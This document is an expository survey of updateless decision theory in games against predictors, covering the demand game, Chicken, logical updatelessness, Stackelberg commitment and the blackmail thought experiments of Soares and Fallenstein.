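A coin that Death cannot foresee is worth a lot more. *Dicing with death* (Schwarz 2017) discusses a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the traveler may pay a small fee to decide by tossing such a coin, which cuts the chance of death from about 1 to ½. With Soares and Levinstein's figures, a fair coin is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $1 = $499.50 before the fee, so a UDT traveler should pay any fee below that. CDT seems to advise against paying, because a traveler who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city already sees a 50 percent chance of survival in staying, so the fee appears to buy nothing.

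Researchers make different assumptions about whether a predictor could foresee an artificial agent's coin tosses. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think it more realistic that a predictor would know only the odds, since an agent's source code reveals how often it takes each action, but the agent can at least generate pseudo-random numbers. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveler, and the best policy is to choose each city half the time. But pseudo-random generators are deterministic, so a predictor that has the generator's program and starting number can compute every toss. Their assumption is safe only if the predictor lacks the starting number or the agent draws on something outside its code.

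Garrabrant suggested treating deterministic and randomizing UDT agents as two different types, but noted that a randomizing agent is a deterministic one with free access to a fair coin. Its policy then includes whether to toss the coin or act directly.

Hiding the coin from the predictor can also put the predictor at a disadvantage. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues consider an investor who may lend $100,000 to a robot's owner. If the investor lends and the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If the robot defects, the investor loses the $100,000 to the owner. Without prediction, the robot would defect, so the investor refuses to lend and both get nothing.

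Suppose prediction is free and the owner is a UDT player who chooses p, the probability that the robot cooperates. If the investor can predict what the robot will do, the investor lends only when it will cooperate. The owner then averages $20,000 × p, so a robot that always cooperates is best. If the investor knows only p, the investor lends as long as the expected gain, 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars, is at least zero, which requires p ≥ 5/6. When the investor lends, the owner averages 20p + 100(1 − p) thousand dollars, which rises as p falls. A UDT owner therefore picks p = 5/6 and averages about $33,300, while the investor breaks even on average.

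When p is exactly 5/6, the investor is indifferent between lending and refusing. The 2024 paper assumes that the predictor breaks such ties in the other player's favor, but concedes that a real investor might refuse in order to push the owner into a better offer. The owner can avoid this by raising p slightly. At 84 percent, for example, the investor expects to gain $800 by lending.

Randomizing doesn't help a UDT player who wants to write 10 in the demand game. The predictor always gets nothing by writing 0, so no change in the odds can make 0 strictly better for it than every other number. If the predictor writes 1 or more, the UDT player cannot get more than 9, however it randomizes. Randomizing doesn't help in Chicken either, because the UDT player already gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, by daring for certain.

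### Predictors that make mistakes

A high demand can succeed even if the predictor is imperfect. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LessWrong user Gram_Stone (2015) reduced the demand game to numbers from 0 to 3, with a payoff only if the two players' numbers sum to 3 or less. The relevant choice is between 1 and 2. The predictor writes 1 if it expects its opponent to write 2, and writes 2 if it expects 1.

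If the predictor is right with probability p, the UDT player gets 2p on average by writing 2, because a mistaken predictor also writes 2 and neither player gets anything. By writing 1, the UDT player gets 1 whether or not the predictor is right, since the numbers sum to 3 or 2. Writing 2 is therefore better whenever p is above ½. Gram_Stone presented this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a commenter pointed out that it is closer to Chicken.

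In the game with numbers up to 10, the accuracy threshold depends on what the predictor writes when it is wrong. Suppose that a mistaken predictor always writes 5. Writing 9 then has an expected payoff of 9p, where p is the probability that the predictor is right. Writing 5 always yields 5, because the predictor writes 5 either way. Writing 6, 7 or 8 yields something only when the predictor is right, and then yields less than 9 would, so these numbers are never best. The UDT player should write 9 if 9p > 5, or p > 5/9, which is about 56 percent accuracy.

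If a mistaken predictor writes 2 instead, the UDT player can safely write 8, and 9 is better only if p is above 8/9. If instead the predictor's only mistake is to guess one too low, it will write one too many, and the UDT player will get nothing whichever positive number it writes. Every demand from 1 to 9 then loses the same share of its value, so 9 remains the best choice at any accuracy above zero. The UDT player therefore can't decide what to write from the predictor's success rate alone.

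Chicken has only two actions, so a mistaken predictor always expects the one the UDT player doesn't take. If the predictor is right with probability a whichever action the UDT player takes, daring earns 4a on average. Swerving earns a × 1 + (1 − a) × 3 = 3 − 2a, because a mistaken predictor expects the UDT player to dare and so swerves too. Daring is better when a is above ½.

Cooperating with a mirroring predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes sense only if the predictor is more accurate. If it is right with probability a, cooperating earns 2a on average and defecting earns a × 1 + (1 − a) × 3 = 3 − 2a, so cooperating is better only when the predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.2.

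### Predictors that don't give their best reply

All the bold choices depend on an opponent that gives in when doing so is to its advantage. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that assuming a best reply limits their results, since it rules out a player who carries out a threat even when this leaves it worse off. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues don't make this assumption, because real people often don't maximize expected utility. They give the example of drivers who learn that self-driving cars drive cautiously and start to cut them off. These drivers respond to the cars' policy, but may not weigh the small risk of a crash rationally.

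In the demand game, a predictor may be willing to give up $1 to stop a greedy player from getting $9. Commenters on Gram_Stone's post discussed a similar case and noted that an opponent who values punishment enough has different payoffs from those in the table. Refusing may then be its best reply, and the two players are in a different game. The UDT player needs to know which game it is in. If the predictor writes 5 whatever it foresees, the UDT player should write 5 too.

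Suppose a share s of predictors behaves this way and the rest give their best reply. The UDT player averages 9(1 − s) by writing 9 and gets 5 from every predictor by writing 5, so writing 9 is better only if s is below 4/9. The calculation is the same for a predictor that sometimes errs and writes 5, because the UDT player's average payoff from writing 9 depends only on how often the predictor also writes 5.

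Macé and colleagues study this problem in a version of Chicken in which the predictor moves first and the agent sees the move before responding. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a predictor that plays its best reply does the following against each of the agent's four policies.

| If the predictor swerves | If the predictor dares | Predictor's choice | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve | Dare | 1 |
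| Dare | Swerve | Dare | 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Swerve | 3 |
| Dare | Dare | Swerve | 4 |

An agent that updates follows the second row, because it picks the best response to whichever move it sees the predictor make, and it gets 1. A UDT agent chooses always to dare and gets 4, because the predictor foresees that it would dare even if that meant a crash, and so swerves.

Macé and colleagues then add a "Crazy" predictor, which dares regardless of the agent's policy. This category includes irrational opponents as well as predictors that dare by mistake or because they wrongly expect the agent to swerve. Macé and colleagues suggest that a real counterpart might refuse to swerve because of some idea of fairness that the agent has not thought of.

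Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is Crazy. An agent that always dares gets 4 from a Normal predictor and 0 from a Crazy one, or 4(1 − c) on average. An agent that yields to a dare gets 1 from either. Always daring is therefore better only if c is below ¾.

The share of Crazy opponents at which a UDT agent should yield depends heavily on how bad a crash is. Macé and colleagues use payoffs in which always daring is worth −10c, where c is that share, and yielding is worth −1, so the agent should yield once c exceeds 1/10. If a crash were disastrous, even a small share would be enough to make the agent yield.

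If the agent adopts the policy of always daring and then sees the predictor dare, it can conclude that the predictor is Crazy, because a Normal one would have swerved. Under UDT, the agent still dares, even though it knows it will crash and could get 1 by swerving. As in counterfactual mugging, it accepts a loss in one case for a larger expected gain across all cases.

This reasoning assumes that the agent considered Crazy predictors when it chose its policy. Macé and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it had never thought of them. Such an agent is certain that always daring will make the predictor swerve. It thinks of the Crazy type only after it sees the predictor dare.

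A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and crashes. Macé and colleagues propose an "open-minded" agent, which should work out the prior it ought to have had if it had known of the Crazy type from the start, find the best policy under that prior, and follow it from then on. The agent does not update on the dare. It considers how common Crazy predictors seemed likely to be before anyone moved, and still takes into account how a Normal predictor would have responded to its policy.

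For example, an open-minded agent might decide that it should have given the two types equal probability. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, always daring is then worth 2 and yielding is worth 1, so the agent dares and crashes, like the closed-minded one. With Macé and colleagues' payoffs, always daring is worth −5 and yielding is worth −1, so the open-minded agent yields.

A Normal predictor can exploit an open-minded agent. Suppose the agent would settle on c = 0.8 once it thought of the Crazy type. Yielding would then be worth 1 and always daring only 0.8, so the agent would swerve. A Normal predictor that foresees this will dare, which makes the agent think of the Crazy type and swerve. The predictor gets 4 and the agent gets 1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have received 4 against the same predictor.

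Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded rule, under which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let an opponent exploit it in this way. They prefer the exploitable rule because yielding is the better policy overall by the agent's own revised prior. An agent that refused to yield just to avoid exploitation would crash into every Crazy predictor it met. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also argues for open-mindedness.

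An agent could try to avoid the problem by reserving some probability from the start for possibilities it hasn't thought of. That might make it more cautious about always daring, but it would still have to decide how to respond when it later thought of one of them. Macé and colleagues leave open how it should set the revised prior. When c is near the threshold, a small difference in that prior determines whether the agent swerves or crashes.

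## When the UDT player does the predicting

Soares and Fallenstein describe a demand game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't really know how UDT works, but remembers hearing that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that if the agent foresees a 9, it will write 1, because a higher number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, and the human leaves with $9.

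The agent's forecast was right, and 1 is the best reply to 9. Soares and Fallenstein still find the result uncomfortable, because the player with far better foresight has lost to the player it can predict. They count the game as a case where UDT picks the wrong policy even when it can prove what every policy would earn, and they compare the human to a player who moves first.

The human has done what a UDT player does when its opponent predicts it and gives the best reply. In both cases, one player picks a number by considering how the other will respond, and the other takes that number as given. The human needs only a rough idea of the agent's policy, which is to give its best reply to whatever it foresees, and doesn't have to simulate anything. The agent knows much more about the human than the human knows about it, but it uses this knowledge only to find out which number it must reply to.

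### Brams's paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven J. Brams made a similar point about games between a person and a superior being. In Chicken, a person who knows the other driver is omniscient dares and gets 4, while the omniscient driver gets 1. A UDT player also dares and gets 4 against a predictor.

Brams looked for this pattern in the 78 structurally distinct games in which two players have two actions each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. The paradox can occur in Chicken and five others. In these six games, if one player is omniscient and the other knows it, the other gets their best outcome and the omniscient player gets something worse. In two further games, the non-omniscient player also does better than the omniscient one, but both would have preferred a different outcome that was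 available in the game.

Omniscience harms the driver who has it only if the other person knows about it. Suppose the person doesn't know that the driver can see the future, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to dare. The omniscient driver gets 4 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 2.5. A driver without foresight would average 2 against the same coin, so secret foresight adds half a point. If the person knows about the foresight, the omniscient driver gets 1.

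Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by changing the rules so that, after their first choices, the players can take turns switching actions before the outcome becomes final. Players then have to think several moves ahead, because their first choices may not determine the outcome. But the demand game has no second round, and Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses once. Jordan adds that omniscience is not the only divine attribute that can be a strategic liability in such games.

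### Declining to look

If the trouble comes from the opponent's confidence that the UDT player will look, the UDT player might avoid it by not looking. The model of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which one player can pay to simulate the other, provides a way to check this. Suppose the UDT player in Chicken can pay a price c, smaller than ½, to learn what the human will do, and that the human can't tell whether it has paid. The game then has three equilibria.

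| Human | UDT player | Human's average | UDT player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | Swerves without looking | 4 | 1 |
| Swerves | Dares without looking | 1 | 4 |
| Dares with probability c | Looks one time in four, otherwise dares without looking | 1 | 4(1 − c) |

In the last row, looking saves the UDT player from a crash with probability c. Swerving gives it 1 more than crashing, so looking raises its average payoff by c, which is exactly the amount deducted for looking. The human gets 1 by swerving and also averages 1 by daring, which gives 4 if the UDT player looks and 0 if it doesn't. Neither player can gain by changing strategy. When c is 0.1, the human dares one time in ten and the UDT player averages 3.6.

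So even a tiny penalty for predicting the human leaves two equilibria that are very good for the UDT player. They disappear only if predicting is always worthwhile. The ability to predict the human does the UDT player little harm by itself, as long as the human can't count on the UDT player to use it.

Some versions of UDT lack this freedom. In 2010, cousin_it remarked that the formal versions at the time had no concept of "stop thinking". If such an agent has enough computing power, it will work out what the human writes, whether or not this is good for it.

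Looking also need not commit the UDT player to a best reply. An updateless agent decides in advance whether an action should depend on a given piece of information, which Soto distinguishes from being afraid to learn it. The agent could therefore foresee the 9 and still write 5. Whether that is a good policy depends on what the human would have written if the UDT player had followed it.

### Is the human a rock?

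In a 2010 reply to cousin_it, Vladimir Nesov argued that the human's success needed no explanation, because the problem stipulates that the weaker player is a "$9 rock". A stone with a 9 painted on it would also win $9 from any sensible opponent, since nothing the opponent does can change the number. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post made the same observation about Chicken, where a rock resting on the gas pedal will beat any intelligent driver. If the human is like this, the UDT player made no mistake in taking the remaining $1, because its opponent was always going to write 9.

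Wei Dai replied to Nesov 13 years later that the human in the story is unlike a rock because the human arrives at 9 by reasoning about the UDT player. If that player had a policy of refusing such demands, the same reasoning would lead to a different number.

The two readings differ in what each policy would earn, as the table shows for the UDT player. In the table, an opponent who adjusts writes whatever number earns the opponent the most against the UDT player's policy.

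| UDT player's policy | Opponent writes 9 regardless | Opponent adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Give the best reply | $1 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | $0 | $5 |

A best-replying UDT player gets a dollar against either opponent, so it can't tell from its payoffs which kind it has been facing. The two opponents differ only in what they would do if the UDT player had a different policy.

Soares and Fallenstein's human is hard to place in either column. The human's argument is about the agent's policy, which suggests the right-hand column, but it relies on what the human has heard about UDT agents in general. If this particular agent had a policy of refusing, the human might still have heard that UDT agents are powerful predictors, drawn the same conclusion and written 9, and then both would have got nothing. The number depends on the agent's policy only if what people say about UDT agents depends on what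 such agents would do. That may well be true of a widely known theory with many adherents, but it is less plausible for a single agent with an unusual policy that no one has heard of.

Gary Drescher raised a more general doubt about Nesov's argument, which Nesov had also applied to a version of Newcomb's problem. Drescher agreed that the weaker party's choice doesn't depend on the agent's in the sense of "depend" that UDT used at the time. But he questioned whether this is the right sense for making decisions, and said that appealing to UDT itself can't settle that. Nesov replied that the arguments behind UDT's notion of dependence might turn out to be strong enough to cover this case too.

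### Logical updatelessness

An ordinary UDT player keeps to its policy whatever it observes, as in counterfactual mugging, so it could refuse if the human's 9 reached it as an observation, say on a slip of paper. It could still give weight to worlds in which the slip has a 5 on it, and ask which policy makes those worlds more likely.

But the UDT player in this game computes the 9 instead of reading it on a slip of paper. If the human is in effect a deterministic program, then "this program outputs 9" is a mathematical truth, like 123 × 456 = 56,088. As Dai explains in the reply to Nesov, UDT 1.1 is not updateless about such truths. Once it has worked one out, it treats that truth as fixed in every world on its list. The human then writes 5 in none of those worlds, so the UDT player gains nothing from a policy of refusing.

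Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy as if certain computable facts, such as what the opponent will do, were not yet known. Consider a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin toss. If the digit is even, Omega rewards people who would have paid, and if it is odd, Omega asks for $100. An agent that hasn't computed the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, values the policy of paying at $4,950, as before, but one that first computes the digit and finds it odd values the same policy at −$100. A logically updateless agent pays even if it has known the digit all along.

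Dai explains how the human can exploit a UDT player that is not logically updateless. The human reasons that, whatever they decide, the UDT player will simulate them, update on the result and give its best reply, so they should demand $9. By the same reasoning, a human playing Chicken should dare against a UDT driver with enough computing power to simulate them. The UDT driver proves that the human will dare, treats this as settled, and swerves. A logically updateless driver would also know that the human will dare, but it would judge its policy as if this were still open. Judged that way, a policy of daring back might well make the human swerve.

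The obvious recommendation is to be logically updateless, but nobody knows quite how. The agent must set aside some of the facts it can compute and keep others, since it needs arithmetic even to see that 9 and 5 sum to more than 10. With ordinary observations, the agent can write down its prior before its sensors deliver anything. Computation has no similar natural cutoff, because the agent may learn the opponent's number from the same calculations it uses to work out what a policy would earn.

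Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests using time as the dividing line. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It picks a policy using these early probabilities, and the policy can use any of the inductor's later results. Because the early probabilities leave the opponent's choice uncertain, they can still represent that choice as correlated with the agent's policy.

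In the demand game, the agent would have to choose its policy after the inductor's probabilities reflected the rules but before they settled on the human writing 9. If the agent waits too long, the 9 is already certain and the agent gives in to it. If it chooses too soon, the probabilities are still chaotic and may lead it to a foolish policy, which it will follow permanently. Demski left open whether there is a principled way to find the right moment.

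*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* offers an explanation of why this is so much harder than ignoring a coin toss. In its account, an agent that is updateless only about its observations hands control to a simple policy that it understands. A logically updateless agent has to choose early, when it can't compute much, so it hands control to a later, more powerful version of itself that it doesn't understand. The early agent must somehow ensure that this later self uses its extra knowledge in the right places and ignores it elsewhere.

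### When refusing pays

Suppose the UDT player has solved this problem and is choosing its policy before it has computed anything about its particular opponent. It thinks a share q of opponents would adjust to its policy and the rest are $9 rocks. If it gives its best reply, every opponent writes 9 and it gets $1. If it always writes 5, it gets $5 from those who adjust and nothing from the rocks, for an average of 5q dollars. Always writing 5 is therefore better whenever q is above 1/5.

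For example, if two in five opponents adjust, refusing earns $2 on average. The UDT player gets nothing from the other three, even though it foresees each time that it could have had a dollar.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a milder way to refuse, which wastes less. Under his proposal, which he introduced for the ultimatum game, a player who receives an unfair offer accepts it with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better to make a fair one. If an even split of $10 is fair, a player who demands $9 should get it slightly less than 5/9 of the time, averaging slightly less than $5.

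The same rule works for a UDT player who predicts the opponent's number in the demand game. When it doesn't give way, it writes 5 and both players get nothing.

| Opponent writes | UDT player gives way with probability just under | Opponent averages just under | UDT player averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

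An opponent who adjusts does best to write 5, which the UDT player always matches. The rocks still write 9, but the UDT player now gets a dollar from them 5/9 of the time. Its average is 5q + (5/9)(1 − q), which is more than $1 if q is above 1/10. This rule does better than refusing outright for any q below 1, and it needs only about half as many opponents who adjust to average more than $1.

In Chicken, a UDT driver who regards mutual swerving as fair would answer a dare by swerving slightly less than three-quarters of the time, so the human would average a little under 3 by daring. To make swerving the human's better choice, the UDT driver must also answer a swerve with a swerve, even though daring would earn it 4 instead of 3. If it dared whenever the human swerved, the human would get only 1 by swerving and would do better on average by daring.

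The rule depends on the human not knowing how the UDT player's random choice will turn out. An opponent who could foresee it would write 9 whenever the UDT player was going to give way and 5 otherwise, and would average at least $7.20.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to decide what is fair. Suppose the UDT player sets its fair share at d dollars, where d is from 2 to 9. It then gives way to a 9 with probability just under (10 − d)/9 and treats other excessive demands the same way. Opponents who adjust leave it d dollars, so its average is dq + (1 − q)(10 − d)/9. When q is above 1/10, this average beats giving way for every value of d, and it rises with d. With q at 0.4, a fair share of $5 brings in about $2.33 and a "fair share" of $9 about $3.67. If the UDT player really believes that opponents will adjust to anything, then by this calculation it should be as greedy as the human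 in Soares and Fallenstein's story.

The even split must therefore come from outside this calculation. Perhaps opponents also have a view about fairness and will adjust only to policies that respect it. Yudkowsky's rule works well if the two views are close. If an opponent sincerely thinks they are due $6 and the UDT player thinks they are due $5, the opponent still gets the $6 about five times in six. But if the UDT player thought it was due $9 itself, it would accept the opponent's demand for $6 only about one time in six.

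### When both players predict

An opponent who reasons about fairness, adjusts to others' policies and expects them to do the same can be treated as another UDT player. Two such players might be able to predict each other by reasoning about each other's code, though they can't do it by simulation alone.

The easy case is two players who run the same program, start from the same prior and have nothing to tell them apart. They must write the same number, so each compares the outcomes of both writing 1, both writing 2 and so on, and finds that 5 is the highest number that pays. This gives the even split that cousin_it expected from two superintelligences. In Chicken, both swerve and get 3 if they don't randomize.

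Labeling the players can undo this. Suppose the rules call one player First and the other Second, and a UDT player thinks it equally likely to be either. Its policy now assigns one number to each label. Writing 5 under both labels earns it $5. Writing 9 as First and 1 as Second earns it $9 half the time and $1 half the time, which also averages $5. The same is true of all eleven ways to split $10 exactly. If the player values money in proportion to its amount, these eleven policies tie under UDT 1.1, and the programmer's tie-breaker will decide who gets the larger share.

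If the programs differ, they don't share a tie-breaker, and each picks its policy by its prior beliefs about the other. If the first player is sure that the second will adjust, and the second is sure that the first will write 9 regardless, the first insists on 9 and gets it. If both are sure that the other will adjust, both insist on 9 and get nothing. For every n from 0 to 10, "write n regardless" and "write 10 − n regardless" are best replies to each other, so every exact split is still an equilibrium when the players can predict each other. This is also why each of them might want to fix its policy before it learns anything about the other's.

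Economists have reached a similar conclusion about programs that can read each other. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) summarizes a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz. If the players submit programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as both players get at least what they could have guaranteed themselves. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so every outcome except the crash can be an equilibrium. For instance, two drivers can get 3 each if both submit a program that swerves against an exact copy of itself and dares against anything else. A driver who submits a different program gets at most 1.

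Fourny wanted a stricter account of mutual prediction that would single out one outcome. He assumes that each player foresees the other's choice correctly and acts rationally, and also that both would still have done so if either had chosen differently. An outcome is then impossible if one of the players could have guaranteed themselves more by taking another action. The method works by elimination:

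1. For each action, find the lowest payoff it can lead to. The highest of these is what the player can guarantee.
2. Strike out every outcome that gives either player less than their guarantee.
3. Repeat, ignoring the outcomes already struck out, until nothing changes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets at least 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by defecting, so each player can guarantee 1. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator would get only 0. In the two remaining outcomes, cooperating gives each player 2 and defecting gives each player 1. Each player can now guarantee 2, which rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. Fourny calls an outcome that survives this elimination a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. He proved that a game without ties never has more than one, and that no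 other outcome is better for both players.

Chicken turns out differently, because no outcome survives elimination. Swerving can lead to 1 and daring to 0, so each driver can guarantee 1, and the first round eliminates the crash. Daring can then lead only to 4, because the other driver must be swerving, so each driver's guarantee rises to 4. But no outcome gives 4 to both. Mutual swerving gives them 3 each, and the other two outcomes give one of them 1, so the second round eliminates all three. Fourny, whose payoffs for Chicken are 3, 2, 1 and 0, finds the same.

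Two copies of a UDT player would reason that they must act alike, so both would swerve. Fourny's method rejects this outcome because either driver, knowing that a crash was impossible, would have preferred to dare. That objection depends on the assumption that one driver could have dared while the other swerved, which is false for two copies of the same program.

Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million games with three actions for each player had an equilibrium of this kind, so about one in four had no surviving outcome. The method does not cover the demand game because many of its payoffs are tied. Either player can leave the other with nothing by writing 10, so each player's guarantee is $0. No outcome pays less than that, so all 121 survive. Fourny suggests adding a little noise to the payoffs to break ties, but the noise would determine which outcomes were eliminated first.

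If the players move in turn, mutual prediction does pick out a single outcome. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) proves that every such game without ties has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, provided the players can see all earlier moves. In one of its examples, Peter chooses whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Cheating can't be the foreseen outcome, because Peter wouldn't have trusted her if he had foreseen it. With cheating ruled out, trusting Mary earns Peter 1 instead of 0, so he trusts her and she cooperates.

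The same reasoning favors the driver who moves first when Chicken is played in turns. A crash can't be the foreseen outcome, because the first driver would have swerved to avoid it. Daring can then lead only to a payoff of 4, so the first driver dares and the second swerves. But a UDT driver who moves second concludes from the same fact that it should always dare, since a first driver who predicts this policy will swerve.

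## How UDT compares with making a commitment

In 2015, LessWrong users argued about why a human can demand the larger share from a UDT player that foresees the demand. One of them saw it as a case of commitment, in which a player gives up some later options and the other player can see this. The economist Thomas Schelling had popularized the idea that players can gain this way. On this view, a predictable human has in effect ruled out writing 5, so the UDT player has no reason to write 5 in reply. The commenter recalled that Schelling's examples mostly involve a player who rules out cheating, which helps both sides, whereas here the human gains at the UDT player's expense.

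Another user objected that the human had made no commitment but had just written a number, and that making a move in a game is not the same as binding oneself. The first user agreed that the two differ in general, but thought they were equivalent here because both narrow the range of moves that the opponent expects.

A third user thought the predictor was unnecessary, since the result is the same if one player shows their number and leaves the room before the other writes anything. This is correct for the demand game, because the best reply to a number is the same whether the UDT player predicts it or sees it.

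The objection is still right about the human's freedom. Someone who shows a 9 and leaves can't take it back, whereas someone who faces a predictor can change their mind until the last moment. But a perfect predictor foresees any change of mind, so it always replies to the number the human finally writes.

The third user also asked why the UDT agent doesn't rewrite itself to demand $9 every time. Doing so would help only if the human learned of the change before choosing a number.

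### The leader's problem

When an opponent predicts a UDT player's choice, the UDT player is in much the same position as the leader in a Stackelberg game. In such a game, the leader moves first and cannot go back on its choice, and the follower sees that choice before moving. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives the standard example of two competing firms that must decide how much to produce. A firm that can fix its quantity before the other chooses may earn much more than it would if both chose at once.

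Let u(x, y) be the leader's payoff when it plays x and the follower plays y, and let r(x) be the follower's best reply to x. The leader chooses the x that maximizes u(x, r(x)). A UDT player solves the same problem when it faces a perfect predictor that plays a best reply, so a leader would also demand 9 in the demand game and dare in Chicken. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for games with simulation. If a subsidy makes simulating always worthwhile, the simulated player becomes the leader, and in every equilibrium it plays the action that is best to commit to.

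Conitzer uses the following game to show why an announcement is not enough. It changes only one of the follower's payoffs from the commitment game, in which a UDT player chose an action that was worse whatever the predictor did. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

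Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. So if they move at the same time, the follower expects Up and plays Left, and both get 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. But if the leader only says it will play Down, it can still gain 1 by switching to Up. The follower knows this, so it ignores the announcement and plays Left.

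A UDT player doesn't have to announce anything to a perfect predictor. It plays Down because a policy of playing Up would lead the predictor to play Left. It has no reason to switch at the last moment, since the predictor would have foreseen the switch.

A leader that can commit to probabilities instead of a single action does even better. If it commits to playing Down with probability 0.51, the follower averages 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left. The follower therefore plays Right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down approaches 0.5, the leader's average approaches 2.5. The leader would lose this advantage if it tossed a coin first and then committed to the resulting action, because the follower would see that action before choosing. A UDT player also can't gain this advantage if the predictor can foresee its coin tosses.

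Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir compared the payoffs of a leader, who can commit to playing each action with a chosen probability, with what the same player could get if both players moved at once. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), they found that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single value in games without special ties. Their main result, in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), is that these payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the player's payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a device such as a traffic light privately recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring their recommendation.

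In Chicken, for example, a device could choose with equal probability among three outcomes: both drivers swerve, or only one of them dares, which can happen in two ways. Each driver would average (3 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 2.67. A driver told to swerve expects 2 from either action, so swerving is a best reply. A leader gets 4, which is more than the device's average and at least as much as any Nash equilibrium gives.

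The demand game shows why the comparison is between sets of payoffs. Its Nash equilibria give a player anything from $0 to $10. A leader can get anything from $9 to $10 in equilibrium, depending on how often an indifferent follower would write 0 in reply to a 10. The leader's range has a higher minimum and the same maximum, but a leader who gets $9 still gets less than the $10 a player gets in the Nash equilibrium where they write 10 and the opponent writes 0.

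This guarantee applies to a UDT player only if the predictor foresees the probabilities of its choices but not its actual choice. Otherwise the UDT player can do worse than in the simultaneous game, as it does in matching pennies. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so the advantage may not carry over to games with several predictors.

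Often the leader can do no better than commit to a single action. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that this action and the follower's best reply are then a Nash equilibrium, provided the game has no special ties. If the leader had a better response to the follower's action, it could commit to playing that response with a very small probability and gain on average without changing what the follower does, so the original commitment would not have been the best one. In these games, being predicted lets a UDT player pick its favorite Nash equilibrium, as it does in Chicken. In Conitzer's game, however, the leader does best with a mixture, and the result is not an equilibrium because the leader would gain by always playing Up if the follower's action stayed fixed.

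### What a commitment needs and UDT doesn't

A leader needs a way to bind itself that it can't undo, such as signing a contract or throwing out its steering wheel, and a chance to do so before the follower moves. A UDT agent needs neither. It acts as a good commitment would have made it act, even if it never had the chance to make one. For example, few people would think to sign a contract about what to do if Omega ever asks for $100 after a coin toss, but a UDT agent pays anyway.

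An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) also values commitments, but whether it makes one depends on when it gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT program that will be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because both copies will then cooperate and each get 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only afterward, it declines, even though its goals are the same, because each copy now treats the other's choice as independent of its own. A UDT program cooperates in either case.

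Unlike UDT alone, a visible commitment works on opponents who can't predict anyone. An ordinary driver doesn't know that a UDT driver has settled on daring, but does notice if that driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. A UDT driver may therefore have good reason to throw it out.

A player can also mislead a predictor, much as it can make a false promise. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a player could hand over fake source code, or change the real code after sharing it. A predictor that suspects this has less reason to give way, just as a driver might not swerve for someone who could have thrown out a spare steering wheel.

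### Ordinary and retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail problems to show what UDT adds to commitment. In the ordinary version, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

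Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT agent that chooses whole policies does better. The researcher reads this agent's policy in its code, so a policy of refusing to pay causes the researcher not to release the virus, and the agent loses nothing.

In "retro blackmail", the researcher steals a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can then modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether an agent with the original code would modify itself to refuse the blackmail.

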